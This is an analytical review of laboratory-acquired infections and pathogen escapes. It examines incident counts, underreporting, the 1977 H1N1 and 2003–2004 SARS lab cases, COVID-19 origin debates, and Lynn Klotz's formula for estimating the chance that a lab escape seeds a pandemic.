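# Laboratory-Acquired Infections and Pathogen Escapes: The Record and the Estimates of Pandemic Risk

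## What counts as an escape, and what the records show

A laboratory-acquired infection is any infection caught through work in or around a laboratory, whether or not the person falls ill. Most of these infections do not spread beyond the worker, but a few have spread to relatives and strangers. Several researchers have tried to estimate how often this happens and how likely one such accident is to start a pandemic.

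### Terms and the basic calculation

An exposure is contact with a pathogen that could have caused an infection, such as a needle prick or a splash in the eye. Most exposures don't lead to infection. An escape happens when a pathogen leaves the laboratory, either in an infected worker's body or by another route, such as waste water or a badly packed shipment. It counts as an escape even if nobody outside is infected. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019), the biosecurity analyst Lynn Klotz treats every undetected infection of a laboratory worker as an escape, because the worker goes home at the end of the day.

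Laboratories grade their containment by biosafety level (BSL), from BSL-1 for microbes that rarely harm anyone to BSL-4 for agents such as Ebola virus. US law also designates some pathogens and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium, as select agents. Laboratories may hold these only under special controls and must report any loss or release.

Estimates of pandemic risk rest on a product of three quantities:

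infections per laboratory-year × number of laboratory-years × seeding probability

A laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year, and the seeding probability is the chance that a single escape grows into a pandemic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has one undetected infection per 100 years of work, that each such infection counts as an escape, and that one escape in 20 seeds a pandemic. If 20 laboratories work for ten years, the expected number of escapes over those 200 laboratory-years is two, and the risk of a pandemic from them is about 10 percent.

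The question became urgent in 2011, when the groups of Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. By 2019, at least 14 laboratories, most of them in Asia, were doing such research, according to Klotz's *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019).

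### Seventy-one events

The first of the three quantities has to come from accident records, none of which is complete. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, tried to gather the publicly known events that involved the most dangerous pathogens and found 71. That figure is not a count of infected people or of laboratory accidents.

They include an event if its pathogen could serve as a weapon, needs similar safeguards, or can cause a pandemic. They exclude infections that health workers caught from patients, infections from live vaccines, and laboratory HIV infections from mishandled specimens. They also say they exclude laboratory-acquired brucellosis, a common but rarely fatal bacterial disease, yet ten of their rows concern *Brucella*, and most of those are anonymous entries from US government reports.

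Manheim and Lewis call their search non-systematic. They began with existing reviews and lists and followed their references. Much of the table comes from three American collections: an appendix to a 2008 environmental impact statement for an animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, the select agent reports to Congress for 2003–2015, and records from 2003–2006 that the Sunshine Project, a now-defunct watchdog group, obtained from US universities. The rest comes from press stories and journal articles.

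A row-by-row count of the table gives the following breakdown.

| What the row describes | Rows |
|---|---|
| Deliberate use or testing on people, proven or alleged | 6 |
| Accident with at least one human infection | 34 |
| Accident with one "possible" human infection | 1 |
| Exposure or breach with no known infection | 18 |
| Infection in animals only | 9 |
| Missing specimens | 3 |

The six deliberate events should not count toward an accident rate. They include the anthrax letters of 2001, the Aum Shinrikyo cult's failed anthrax attack in Tokyo, and alleged human testing in Iraq and North Korea.

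Three of the 34 accidents that infected people differ in kind from the rest: the 1977 influenza, which infected millions and whose source is disputed; the 1979 release of anthrax from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk, which killed around a hundred people; and an alleged leak from a Russian weapons programme in 1999. Excluding the further cases that the 2004 SARS infections in Beijing caused outside the laboratory, the other 31 accidents infected about 40 people in total, all in or near a laboratory. Three of them died: a medical photographer who worked a floor above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham in 1978, a Russian researcher who pricked herself with an Ebola-contaminated needle in 2004, and a plague researcher in Chicago in 2009.

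The events on the list that involved no infection vary widely in seriousness. In one, equipment failed at a US National Institutes of Health building and nobody was exposed. In another, a company that made test kits mistakenly included the influenza strain of the 1957 pandemic and sent it to nearly 6,500 laboratories worldwide in 2004–2005. Much of the population had been born after that strain stopped circulating and had presumably never been exposed to it. This was probably one of the most dangerous events on the list, but a count of infections leaves it out because nobody was infected.

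The table also contains errors. It has two entries for 1978 at Plum Island, the US government's foot-and-mouth laboratory, that probably describe a single event. One lists two infected steers, and the other lists "many cows" and has the pathogen and type columns swapped. The table classifies smallpox and cowpox, both viruses, as bacteria. The last row records anthrax in Winnipeg in 2016, but the Reuters story cited for it is about an Ebola scare. And because the government reports withhold names and places, one of their anonymous *Brucella* infections could be the same one that the table lists separately for Texas A&M University in 2006. These errors don't change the overall picture much, but the second digit of any rate derived from the table is unreliable.

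The 71 events over the 41 years from 1975 to 2016 average 1.73 a year. The rate for accidents that infected people is 0.83 a year. The table doesn't give the number of laboratories operating, so these are not rates per laboratory and can't be used directly in the three-part calculation.

The events are also spread unevenly over time, which the average does not show. Only ten of the 65 accidental events date from the 27 years before 2002, while 28 date from 2003 to 2006, the four years that the Sunshine Project's requests covered. Manheim and Lewis think missing records explain the low early count better than safe laboratories do, though they add that US research on possible bioterror agents grew quickly after 2001 and may have brought more accidents. The geographic pattern also suggests that the count depends on access to records, since 50 of the 65 accidental events took place in the United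 States, where the law lets outsiders ask for documents.

This is why they call the list a lower bound, and a large underestimate. A worker who reports an accident risks blame, the laboratory risks losing funding, and a government risks embarrassment. The list's sources also overlap little. Many of the Sunshine Project's events are missing from the select agent reports for the same years, and those reports lack events that newspapers had covered. When several incomplete lists of the same kind of event share few entries, the full number is likely to be much larger than the count on any one list.

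### Other counts

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched the medical literature and three specialist databases for infections with any pathogen, excluding reports of exposure without infection. They found 309 infected people, 51 pathogens and eight deaths. Half of the infections were with the bacterium *Salmonella* Typhimurium, and 109 of those belonged to one outbreak among students and staff of teaching and clinical laboratories across 38 US states. Few infections involved the viruses that matter most for pandemic risk. SARS accounted for four, and influenza and the virus that causes COVID-19 for one each, together about 2 percent of the total.

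Blacksell and colleagues counted escapes separately and found 16. Their definition is wider than the one used here because it includes pathogens that got out of a safety cabinet but stayed in the building. Twelve of the 16 got outside the building. One of these, at a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, in 2019, led to 10,528 cases of brucellosis, over thirty times the number of laboratory-acquired infections in the review. The two categories also overlap. Some of the *Salmonella* patients were children who lived with someone from a laboratory, so their infections resulted from an escape, but the original reports did not separate them from the students and staff.

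A later review by some of the same researchers, Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, covers 2000 to 2024 and counts 712 infections from 250 reports, compared with 94 reports in the earlier review. Three more years of accidents can hardly have more than doubled the total from two decades, so most of the increase probably comes from how the reviewers searched and what they included.

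The largest collection of biosafety incidents so far, compiled by a team led from Mahidol University in Bangkok, lists 1,126 from 1900 to 2025, with 148 outbreaks and 81 deaths. The University of Minnesota's CIDRAP news service reported the results in *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths*. Deaths depended mainly on how dangerous the pathogen was, while outbreaks depended more on what had gone wrong, most of all on whether someone had handled a live pathogen as if it had been killed.

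All of these counts depend on somebody choosing to publish. Canada, by contrast, has required every laboratory with a licence for human pathogens to report its incidents to a national system since the end of 2015. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) analyses the 928 reports for 2016–2022. Investigators ruled out 101 of them. Of the rest, 361 were confirmed exposure incidents, which affected 781 people. Another 355 involved no exposure, and in most of these a laboratory found that it had, or had grown, a pathogen that its licence did not cover. Ten of the exposure incidents led to a confirmed infection and another 15 to a suspected one.

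Canada also publishes the number of active licences, so its figures allow a rough rate. The seven years add up to 6,795 licence-years. The ten confirmed infections give a rate of 1.5 per thousand licence-years, and including suspected infections raises it to 3.7. A licence is not quite the same as a laboratory, and the pathogens are mostly everyday ones. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections, six of them involving *Salmonella* or *E. coli*. Applying the rate to laboratories that handle dangerous influenza viruses would be a guess, but it has a known denominator, which all of the worldwide counts lack.

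Nobody can rank these totals or add them up, because they count different things and can overlap. The 71 are events, some of which infected no one, the 309 are people, half of them infected with *Salmonella*, and the 928 are forms that laboratories filed. The same accident can appear in several collections. The SARS infections of 2003–2004 are in both Manheim and Lewis's table and Blacksell and colleagues' review, which lists them once among the infections and again among the escapes.

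### How much goes unreported

The best measurement of how many infections go unpublished comes from Belgium. *Laboratory-Acquired Infections in Belgium* (Willemarck, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues, 2015) describes two anonymous online surveys about the years 2007 to 2012. One went to safety officers and occupational health staff at 206 institutions, and the other to 873 employees at 26 selected institutions. Respondents reported 140 infections, of which 75 to 94 remained after the researchers removed likely duplicates and misunderstandings. (Manheim and Lewis misquote this as 74 to 95.) The scientific literature since 2000 contained three Belgian cases.

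Official records also missed most of the infections. The researchers could find only two of the 75 to 94, both tuberculosis, in the records of the Belgian fund for occupational diseases. A royal decree required employers to notify the labour ministry of serious releases, but no employer had ever done so. Safety and health staff did not hear of many infections within their own institutions. Employees reported 68 infections and safety and health staff reported 26, even though 25 of the 26 institutions in the employees' survey had also taken part in the staff survey.

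Respondents said that a link to work had been proven in only about 45 percent of the cases, so the survey may include infections caught elsewhere, such as salmonellosis from food. Counting only the proven cases still leaves 30 to 40 infections, more than ten times the published number. The survey also missed any infections among the employees who did not respond, who were more than half of those invited.

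Evidence from the United States supports the same conclusion. A 2019 review by Su and colleagues covered published workplace investigations in the United States between 2006 and 2015. Manheim and Lewis report that it contained only three of their 71 events, but many of the 71 happened elsewhere, earlier, or without infecting anyone. About 17 rows of the table describe human infections in that country and period, so three out of 17 is a fairer figure, though still low.

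The widest gap was at Fort Detrick, the centre of the old US biological weapons programme. Congressional pressure in the 1970s led to the disclosure of three deaths there. Decades later Rusnak and colleagues, whose work Manheim and Lewis cite, reviewed the programme's medical records for 1943 to 1969 and found 423 infections. Those laboratories were secret, and for much of the period they lacked modern safety equipment and vaccines, so their infection rate is a poor guide to the rate in laboratories today. The example does show that many infections can stay hidden until someone examines the medical records.

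However, more reports can be a sign of better reporting, so the alarming totals that sometimes reach the press don't necessarily mean more accidents. Since 2008, US laboratories have reported hundreds of "possible release" events with select agents every year. According to Manheim and Lewis, only about 1 percent of these led to an infection, or one or two infections a year. A growing share of those infections caused no symptoms and were found only through blood tests. Manheim and Lewis conclude that the true number of accidents has probably held steady or fallen while the number of reports rose. In Canada, where investigators first confirm that an exposure took place, about 7 percent of exposure incidents led to a confirmed or suspected infection. The gap with the US rate may reflect what each country counts as an incident more than any difference in safety.

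The trend in Canada's figures is also hard to interpret. Confirmed exposure incidents fell from 9.4 per 100 licences in 2018 to 3.7 in 2022, and Balbontin and colleagues reported a decline. For 2024, Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) counted 71 incidents, or 6.75 per 100 licences, affecting 132 people in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*. The counts alone cannot show whether work became riskier again or laboratories became more willing to report.

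Some accidents are more likely to go unreported than others, and for pandemic risk this may matter more than how many go unreported overall. An outbreak is much harder to overlook than an infection that ends with one technician, at least when someone connects the outbreak to a laboratory. In the Mahidol collection, 13 percent of incidents led to outbreaks. This figure probably overstates the chance that a laboratory accident spreads, because accidents that infect no one else are the most likely to be missing from the collection.

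## The 1977 influenza and the SARS laboratory infections of 2003–2004

In 1977 an influenza virus that had died out twenty years earlier returned and caused a pandemic. In 2003 and 2004 workers at three Asian laboratories caught SARS in the laboratory, and one of them passed it on to people outside, causing a small outbreak. Both cases are often cited in arguments about laboratory escapes, but they are evidence for different things, because nobody knows whether the 1977 virus came from a laboratory.

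### The return of H1N1

The 1977 virus belonged to H1N1, the subtype of influenza that caused the 1918 pandemic and then circulated in people until 1957. According to Rozo and Gronvall's *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), Chinese scientists isolated it almost simultaneously in Tientsin, Liaoning and Jilin in May 1977. Soviet health officials found it in Moscow that November. The Soviet Union was the first country to report it to the World Health Organization (WHO), so it became known as Russian flu. By January 1978 it had reached the United States. At the US Air Force Academy in Colorado, 3,280 cadets, 76 percent of the total, fell ill within nine days, and the academy suspended all training.

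Nearly all the patients were young, though accounts of the upper age limit range from 20 to 26. *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* attributes the age pattern to the absence of H1N1 after 1957, when other subtypes replaced it. People under 20 had never been exposed to an H1N1 virus, while most older people had some immunity left from childhood. Earlier pandemic viruses had displaced their predecessors, but the 1977 virus circulated alongside H3N2, the subtype already present.

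The illness was mild. Rozo and Gronvall cite a death rate of about 5 per 100,000 people, compared with 6 for typical seasonal influenza. Some popular accounts nevertheless give a worldwide toll of 700,000, which they take from a 2009 paper by Michaelis, Doerr and Cinatl. *Novel swine-origin influenza A virus in humans* lists the number as "0.7 million" in a table, without a source or method. The same row wrongly describes the virus as identical to the 1918 virus.

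The review's other figures also make it hard to accept that the returning virus killed 700,000 people. Michaelis and colleagues estimate that seasonal influenza kills 250,000 to 500,000 people a year, so 700,000 deaths between 1977 and 1979 would be about normal for two years. They also report that H3N2 has caused almost 14 times as many deaths as H1N1 since 1970. The 700,000 figure might be roughly right for all influenza deaths in the period, but it is not the number of additional deaths caused by the return of H1N1.

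In the accepted manuscript of *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026), Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues wrote that the 1977 influenza caused "over 700,000 deaths globally". In the published version, they replaced that figure with a statement that estimates vary widely and that the excess deaths fell mostly on older people. The change matters because the 1977 influenza accounted for nearly all of the 702,267 deaths they had counted in the manuscript, from 70 incidents since 1901.

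### Evidence that people brought it back

Influenza viruses make frequent errors when they copy their genes, so a strain that circulates for decades changes a great deal. But the 1977 virus had hardly changed since about 1950, as Nakajima, Desselberger and Palese (1978) first showed in *Recent human influenza A (H1N1) viruses are closely related genetically to strains…*. According to the epidemiologist Donald Burke in *How an accidental virus release triggered 1977's 'Russian flu'* (2024), they cut the viral genome into pieces with enzymes and separated the pieces by size and electrical charge. The resulting pattern of spots, a kind of fingerprint, was essentially the same as that of the old strains.

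Rozo and Gronvall later compared the sequences of hemagglutinin, a protein on the surface of the virus, in strains from 1947 to 1957 and from 1977. The closest matches to the 1977 strains were from Albany, Rome and Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri, between 1948 and 1951. Rozo and Gronvall report four differences among the protein's 566 amino acids, but also give the match as 98.4 percent, which would mean nine differences. Either number is very small for a quarter of a century of evolution.

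Nakajima and colleagues suggested that the virus might have survived in an animal in which it barely changes, or frozen somewhere in nature. Nobody has found such an animal, and influenza has no known dormant phase in people. In 2006 researchers who had found H1N1 in meltwater from Siberian lakes proposed that migrating birds had brought the virus from there. Two years later critics showed that the meltwater strain had come from a laboratory. The 1977 virus was therefore probably stored in a laboratory freezer, as *The re-emergence of H1N1 influenza virus in 1977* (2010) also suggests.

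Many of the 1977 isolates were also temperature-sensitive, meaning they could not multiply at higher temperatures. Vaccine researchers use this property as a sign that they have weakened a live virus. It was more common among the 1977 isolates than among strains from 1950. The genetic match suggests that somebody had stored the virus, and the temperature sensitivity is weaker evidence that they had been using it for vaccine work.

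### Laboratory accident, vaccine trial or weapon

In 1978, the WHO ruled out a laboratory accident because Soviet and Chinese researchers said their laboratories had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time. Those researchers would have been responsible for any accident, so their denial deserves little weight.

Rozo and Gronvall's better objection is that the virus turned up in three places in northeast China at almost the same time, while a single accident should start in one place. But the objection depends on the virus being new in May 1977. Burke cites a 2010 genetic study that dated the common ancestor of the 1977 samples to April or May 1976. If the virus had been spreading for a year, it could have travelled from one city to all three places before anybody sampled it.

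They also reviewed 41 publications that offered an explanation, and found that later ones were more likely to favour a laboratory accident, especially after the dispute over gain-of-function research began. Politics may well have influenced the authors, but that doesn't affect whether their conclusions were correct.

Rozo and Gronvall favour a vaccine trial as the explanation. Researchers in China and the Soviet Union were testing live influenza vaccines, which contain a weakened virus that can still multiply. Between 1962 and 1973 almost 40,000 Soviet children took part in eight such trials, and a plant in Odessa was mass-producing a live H1N1 vaccine in 1977. Researchers also had a new reason to work on H1N1. In February 1976 a swine H1N1 virus killed a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and infected more than 200 others. The virus never spread beyond the base, but in March President Ford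 announced that the government would vaccinate the whole US population, and scientists in other countries started their own vaccine programmes.

A vaccine trial could have released the old virus in two ways. The vaccine may have contained a strain that its makers had not weakened enough, or researchers may have run a challenge study, in which they vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them to test the vaccine.

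The most direct evidence for a trial is a private remark by C. M. Chu, China's leading influenza expert, which the virologist Peter Palese reported in 2004. Palese, one of the three who had matched the virus to the strains from 1950, wrote that it was thought to come from vaccine trials in the Far East in which several thousand military recruits were challenged with live H1N1. Chu was in a position to know, but the account is second-hand, and no records of the trial have been found. Chu also co-wrote the 1978 article that Rozo and Gronvall cite for the WHO's finding that the laboratories had not been working with H1N1. If his later account is true, the earlier denial was at best incomplete.

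The timing also casts doubt on the idea that the Fort Dix outbreak prompted the vaccine trial. If the virus was already spreading in April or May 1976, scientists had only two or three months after the death at Fort Dix to thaw an old strain, prepare a vaccine and recruit thousands of soldiers, which seems very fast. However, genetic dates have a margin of error, and the ancestor of the 1977 samples may have been multiplying in a laboratory before it infected anyone. The trial could also have been part of one of the older vaccine programmes, unrelated to Fort Dix.

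A deliberate release is the least likely of the three. The Soviet Union had a huge biological weapons programme, influenza can put soldiers out of action, and the outbreak affected people of military age. But it also affected schoolchildren, and immunity explains the age pattern. Military doctors probably also investigated and recorded outbreaks better than universities did. The Soviet programme used influenza preparedness mainly as a cover story for work on other diseases, and experts don't think it seriously pursued influenza as a weapon. A weapon that spread first through China and the Soviet Union would also have been a strange choice for Moscow. Rozo and Gronvall do not completely rule out a deliberate release.

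They conclude that most of the evidence favours a vaccine trial or vaccine development gone wrong, though nobody can settle the matter without new records. Burke comes to a similar view but calls the event an accidental release in China, which could mean either a vaccine whose virus was not weakened enough or an escape from a research setting. Vaccine work of some kind looks like the best explanation, but which kind is still a guess.

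### What 1977 can be used for

An outbreak caused by a vaccine trial is human-caused, but it is not a laboratory escape for the purpose of calculating accident rates. In a challenge study, the virus spreads from people whom researchers infected on purpose, not from a worker infected by accident, so better gloves or air filters would not prevent the outbreak. Similarly, in 1955 Cutter Laboratories in California sold polio vaccine that still contained live virus, and the resulting infections severely paralysed 164 people and killed ten. Dhawan and colleagues include this among their laboratory-associated outbreaks, but the virus left the building in the vaccine itself. Including such events in a rate of infections per laboratory-year would mix two kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

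For this reason, Rozo and Gronvall think the 1977 influenza has little relevance to the debate over gain-of-function research. They add that even if a laboratory accident caused it, the accident would have happened without modern safety rules and equipment. They also wrote in 2015, before COVID-19, that probably no laboratory accident had yet caused a global epidemic. A published response, *The 1977 H1N1 Influenza Virus Reemergence Demonstrated Gain-of-Function Hazards*, took the opposite view, and Rozo and Gronvall replied.

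Ron Fouchier, whose group had created one of the H5N1 viruses that spread between ferrets, had made a similar point seven months earlier in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), a reply to critics who had estimated the risk of such research. Influenza laboratories in 1977 had little containment, he wrote, and researchers tested both weakened and ordinary strains on people, so nobody can conclude that the virus escaped from a modern high-containment laboratory. Fouchier was defending his own work, but he is right on this point, and the 1977 outbreak therefore cannot be used to estimate how often workers in such laboratories become infected.

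The 1977 influenza is more useful for estimating a later step in the calculation, the seeding probability, because how the virus got out matters much less there. The strain was already adapted to people, a generation had no immunity to it, and it reached most of the world within about a year of its detection. This shows that the probability is not zero, but we can't estimate it from one case without knowing how many other releases of influenza died out unnoticed, and nobody knows that.

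### SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing

SARS is a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus. About 8,000 people caught it and nearly 800 died before the epidemic ended in July 2003. Laboratories kept the virus for research, and within nine months of the epidemic's end, workers at three of them had caught it. Dhawan and colleagues compile the investigations of these laboratory infections.

The first of the SARS laboratory infections was that of a graduate student in Singapore in August 2003. The student was working with West Nile virus in a BSL-3 laboratory at the Environmental Health Institute, and investigators found that the samples also contained the SARS virus. The laboratory had poor records, missing or faulty equipment and problems with its air filters, and the student had too little training for BSL-3 work. The infection was discovered when the student fell ill and went to hospital.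 By then the student had had 84 contacts, half of them at work. Of these, 25 went into home quarantine, and none of the 84 caught SARS.

In Taipei that December, a scientist working with SARS in a BSL-4 laboratory at a military research institute found a leaking bag of waste. Hurrying to catch a flight, the scientist cleaned up the spill without proper protective equipment and did not disinfect it adequately. The scientist then flew to a conference in Singapore, exposing passengers and airline staff, and was diagnosed only after returning home and becoming ill. Early reports said 95 contacts were quarantined, and the WHO later put the number at 74, but again nobody else caught the disease. WHO investigators found that shifts lasted 12 to 14 hours and that there was no procedure for reporting accidents.

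The outbreak in Beijing was worse. The first patient was a graduate student interning at the National Institute of Virology, in a department that studied viral diarrhoea. She did not work with SARS or in a BSL-3 laboratory, and how she caught it is unknown. She travelled home by train while ill and entered hospital with pneumonia in March 2004. The outbreak became public only in April, when a nurse who had caught the disease from her was diagnosed. The nurse infected five more people. The student's mother, who had looked after her, died. A postdoctoral researcher at the same institute, who was infected separately, also fell ill in April.

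Investigators then found two more cases at the institute, both from February. According to official reports, a doctoral student had not properly inactivated the virus in a sample and contaminated the electron microscopy room, where a second student became infected. The laboratory had been relying on a solution that nobody had verified would inactivate the virus. Both students had been in hospital that month, but the joint report by the WHO and China omitted their cases, and antibody tests confirmed the infections only in May. Dhawan and colleagues suggest that the institute may have known about the infections earlier and not disclosed them.

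These late discoveries explain why the totals for Beijing differ. The early count of nine consists of the intern, her mother, the nurse, the nurse's five contacts and the postdoctoral researcher. Adding the two February cases gives 11. The table by Manheim and Lewis lists two infected researchers with spread to "6 or 11" people in the community, plus the mother. The correct number is six. The 11 is almost certainly the total number of cases, including laboratory workers, entered in the wrong place.

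| | Singapore | Taipei | Beijing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory institutes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Infected laboratory workers | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| People infected outside the laboratory | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Deaths | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The number of escapes depends on what one counts. Some accounts list three, one for each institute. Dhawan and colleagues count six, one for each infected worker, which fits the definition used here because each worker carried the virus out of the building. The number of separate accidents is probably between three and six, because two of the Beijing infections seem to have come from one badly treated sample.

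Only the Beijing intern is known to have infected anyone else, and the outbreak ended after seven further cases. Officials quarantined 747 people at the institute, and Dhawan and colleagues credit quarantine and isolation with stopping the spread. Containment was also easier because SARS rarely infects people without making them ill, so health workers could find and isolate most patients. Influenza is much harder to stop this way, because people can spread it while they have mild symptoms or none. The SARS cases therefore probably make an influenza escape look easier to contain than it would be.

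A laboratory infection can also go unnoticed even when the worker is seriously ill. The Singapore student and the Beijing intern were not supposed to be working with SARS, so neither had an obvious reason to suspect it.

### Polio in the sewage and influenza in the post

An infection without symptoms is harder still to notice. In November 2022, routine tests of sewage around Dutch facilities that work with poliovirus found wild type 3 virus, which had been declared eradicated in 2019. Health officials tested staff who had access to the virus and in December identified one infected employee, who felt well. The employee stayed in isolation until the virus disappeared from stool samples in January 2023, and nobody else is known to have caught it. Without the sewage tests, this infection would probably have gone unrecorded. Few laboratories have such monitoring, and it works for polio because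 infected people shed the virus in their stool.

The influenza test kits of 2004–2005 came close to repeating the conditions of 1977. They contained a 1957 strain of H2N2, a subtype that stopped circulating in 1968, and 2,750 of the laboratories that received them were in the United States. The recipients expected an ordinary influenza sample, so they had no reason to take special precautions. Canada's national microbiology laboratory identified the strain in March 2005, and the WHO then asked laboratories to destroy their samples. Fouchier wrote that there had been no recorded accidental releases in more than a century of influenza research. His claim may not cover the kits, because they came from a commercial supplier, but a pandemic strain had still left secure storage and reached thousands of laboratories.

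### COVID-19

Whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident is unresolved. A WHO mission to China in 2021 judged a laboratory origin extremely unlikely. In 2025, the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens found that spread from animals had the most support, but it could not exclude a laboratory accident because China had not provided all the information it requested. US intelligence agencies are divided. In 2023, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin, while the FBI and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory origin. In January 2025, the CIA also came to favour a laboratory origin, with low confidence. China's government rejects a laboratory origin.

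Scientists have tended to favour a natural origin for COVID-19. In a survey of 168 experts that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published in 2024, respondents on average gave a 77 percent probability to a natural origin and 21 percent to a research accident. Those who favour an animal source cite the early cluster of cases at a Wuhan market and traces of the virus at stalls that sold wildlife. Those who suspect an accident point out that Wuhan has two major coronavirus research centres and that several early patients had no link to the market. Nobody has publicly produced an infected animal from the market's supply chain, or a record showing that a laboratory held the virus before the outbreak.

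## How Klotz calculates the probability of an escape

Klotz, a physical biochemist, was on the Harvard faculty in the 1970s and became a fellow of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in 2005. After Fouchier announced his H5N1 results in 2011, Klotz set out to calculate how likely such a virus was to escape and start a pandemic. According to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, his first estimate, in 2012, was about a 50 percent chance that a pathogen would escape within five and a half years from one of the laboratories working on SARS viruses or especially risky influenza strains. Klotz later called that estimate out of date.

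### The formula

His estimates since 2014 all use the same formula:

E = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × Y)

In Klotz's calculation, p is the probability that one laboratory has an undetected infection in one year, N is the number of laboratories, Y is the number of years, and E is the probability of at least one escape. The probability that a laboratory has no undetected infection in a year is 1 − p. If laboratory-years are independent, the probability of no undetected infection in any of the N × Y laboratory-years is (1 − p)^(N × Y), so E = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × Y).

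When escapes are rare, E is almost equal to p × N × Y, the expected number of escapes. At higher rates, E is lower than the expected number. If the expected number is two, for example, the chance of at least one escape is about 86 percent.

In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) calculated p, the yearly probability of an escape from one laboratory, using a study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The study documented four undetected or unreported infections between 2004 and 2010 at laboratories registered to hold select agents. An average of 292 laboratories over seven years makes 2,044 laboratory-years, so p is about 0.2 percent. Klotz and Sylvester assumed that ten laboratories would work on dangerous influenza viruses for ten years, which gives an 18 percent chance of at least one escape.

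They also calculated a worst case, with a p of 2.4 percent, based on the first official risk assessment for the planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. That assessment estimated the chance of a damaging release of foot-and-mouth virus at about 70 percent over 50 years. The figure is a poor substitute for p because it concerns a livestock virus, which could escape by routes other than an infected worker. The government later cut its estimate by a factor of more than 600, to 0.11 percent over 50 years, and a National Research Council committee rejected the new figure as far too optimistic.

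In a 2015 letter, *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz kept the p of 0.2 percent but assumed 30 laboratories, twice the number affected by a pause in US government funding. He also pointed out that people easily misread a low rate. If p is one in 500, the average wait for an escape is 500 laboratory-years, but the chance of at least one escape within that time is 63 percent. Thirty laboratories accumulate 500 laboratory-years in less than 17 years.

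| Estimate | p per year | Laboratories | Years | Chance of an escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.2% | 10 | 10 | 18% |
| 2014, worst case | 2.4% | 10 | 10 | 91% |
| 2015 | 0.2% | 30 | 10 | 45% |
| 2019, select agent reports | 0.246% | 14 | 5 | 16% |
| 2019, NIH reports | 1.6–2.8% | 14 | 5 | 68–87% |

Klotz's main value of p has hardly changed since 2014. The results of 16, 18 and 45 percent differ mainly because they cover 70, 100 and 300 laboratory-years.

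### The 2019 calculation

Klotz gives the fullest version of his calculation in a 2019 manuscript, *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*. He went through the official US reports on select agents for 2003 to 2017 and looked for infections that nobody had noticed or reported before the worker went home. The descriptions are short, so he often had to infer whether an infection fit this definition. He found ten such infections and four doubtful ones in 4,067 laboratory-years.

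Klotz counted laboratories by searching abstracts of papers published between 2012 and November 2018, and found 14 institutions that had made or studied the influenza viruses he was worried about. He calls this a minimum because the search would miss unpublished work and some papers in other languages. But he assumes that all 14 do this research continuously for five years, even though they produced only 17 papers between them in almost seven years.

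The calculation then runs as follows:

- p = 10 / 4,067 = 0.00246, or 0.246 percent a year
- 14 laboratories × 5 years = 70 laboratory-years
- chance of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − 0.00246)^70 = 0.158, or about 16 percent
- chance of a pandemic = 0.158 × 0.15 = 0.024, or about 2.4 percent

The 0.15 in the last line is the seeding probability, which Klotz chose from the range of 5 to 40 percent given by earlier modelling. The chance of a pandemic in a single year is about 0.5 percent. Including the four doubtful infections raises the five-year chance of an escape to 21 percent.

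The last step is a shortcut that gives the virus only one chance to spread, even if several escapes happen. This makes almost no difference when escapes are rare, but it matters a lot in the worst case of 2014. Klotz and Sylvester multiplied the 91 percent chance of at least one escape by a seeding probability of 30 percent and got a 27 percent chance of a pandemic. But a 91 percent chance of at least one escape implies two or three escapes on average, and if each has its own 30 percent chance of seeding a pandemic, the total is about 51 percent.

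### The ten infections

The manuscript's table shows that the ten people were infected in only seven events. Three of them caught tularaemia, a bacterial disease, because of the same mistake in 2004. According to CDC's *Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents or Toxins*, a laboratory had misidentified a virulent strain, so the three handled it at BSL-2, which did not protect them from inhaling it. Two others caught Q fever, also a bacterial disease, in a single event in 2015.

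The formula requires independent infections, so a cluster should count once. Counting seven events gives a p of 0.17 percent and lowers the five-year chance of an escape from 16 to about 11 percent. Klotz doesn't make this correction, and he seems to have switched from counting events to counting people. He says that the 2019 table agrees exactly with the CDC's four infections for 2004–2010, but the table lists six people in four events for that period. The small rise in p between 2014 and 2019 comes from the switch in counting.

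The chance of a pandemic hardly changes, though, because three infected workers who go home are more likely to start an outbreak than one. A calculation that accounts for the size of each event still gives about 2.4 percent.

All ten infections were with the bacteria that cause tularaemia, brucellosis and Q fever, which seldom or never pass from person to person. In a reader comment on Klotz's supplement in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Sam Telford objected that someone with tularaemia is no risk to the community except in unusual circumstances. This is correct, but it doesn't refute the calculation, because Klotz uses these infections only to estimate how often workers become infected and takes the chance of further spread from models of other diseases, mainly influenza.

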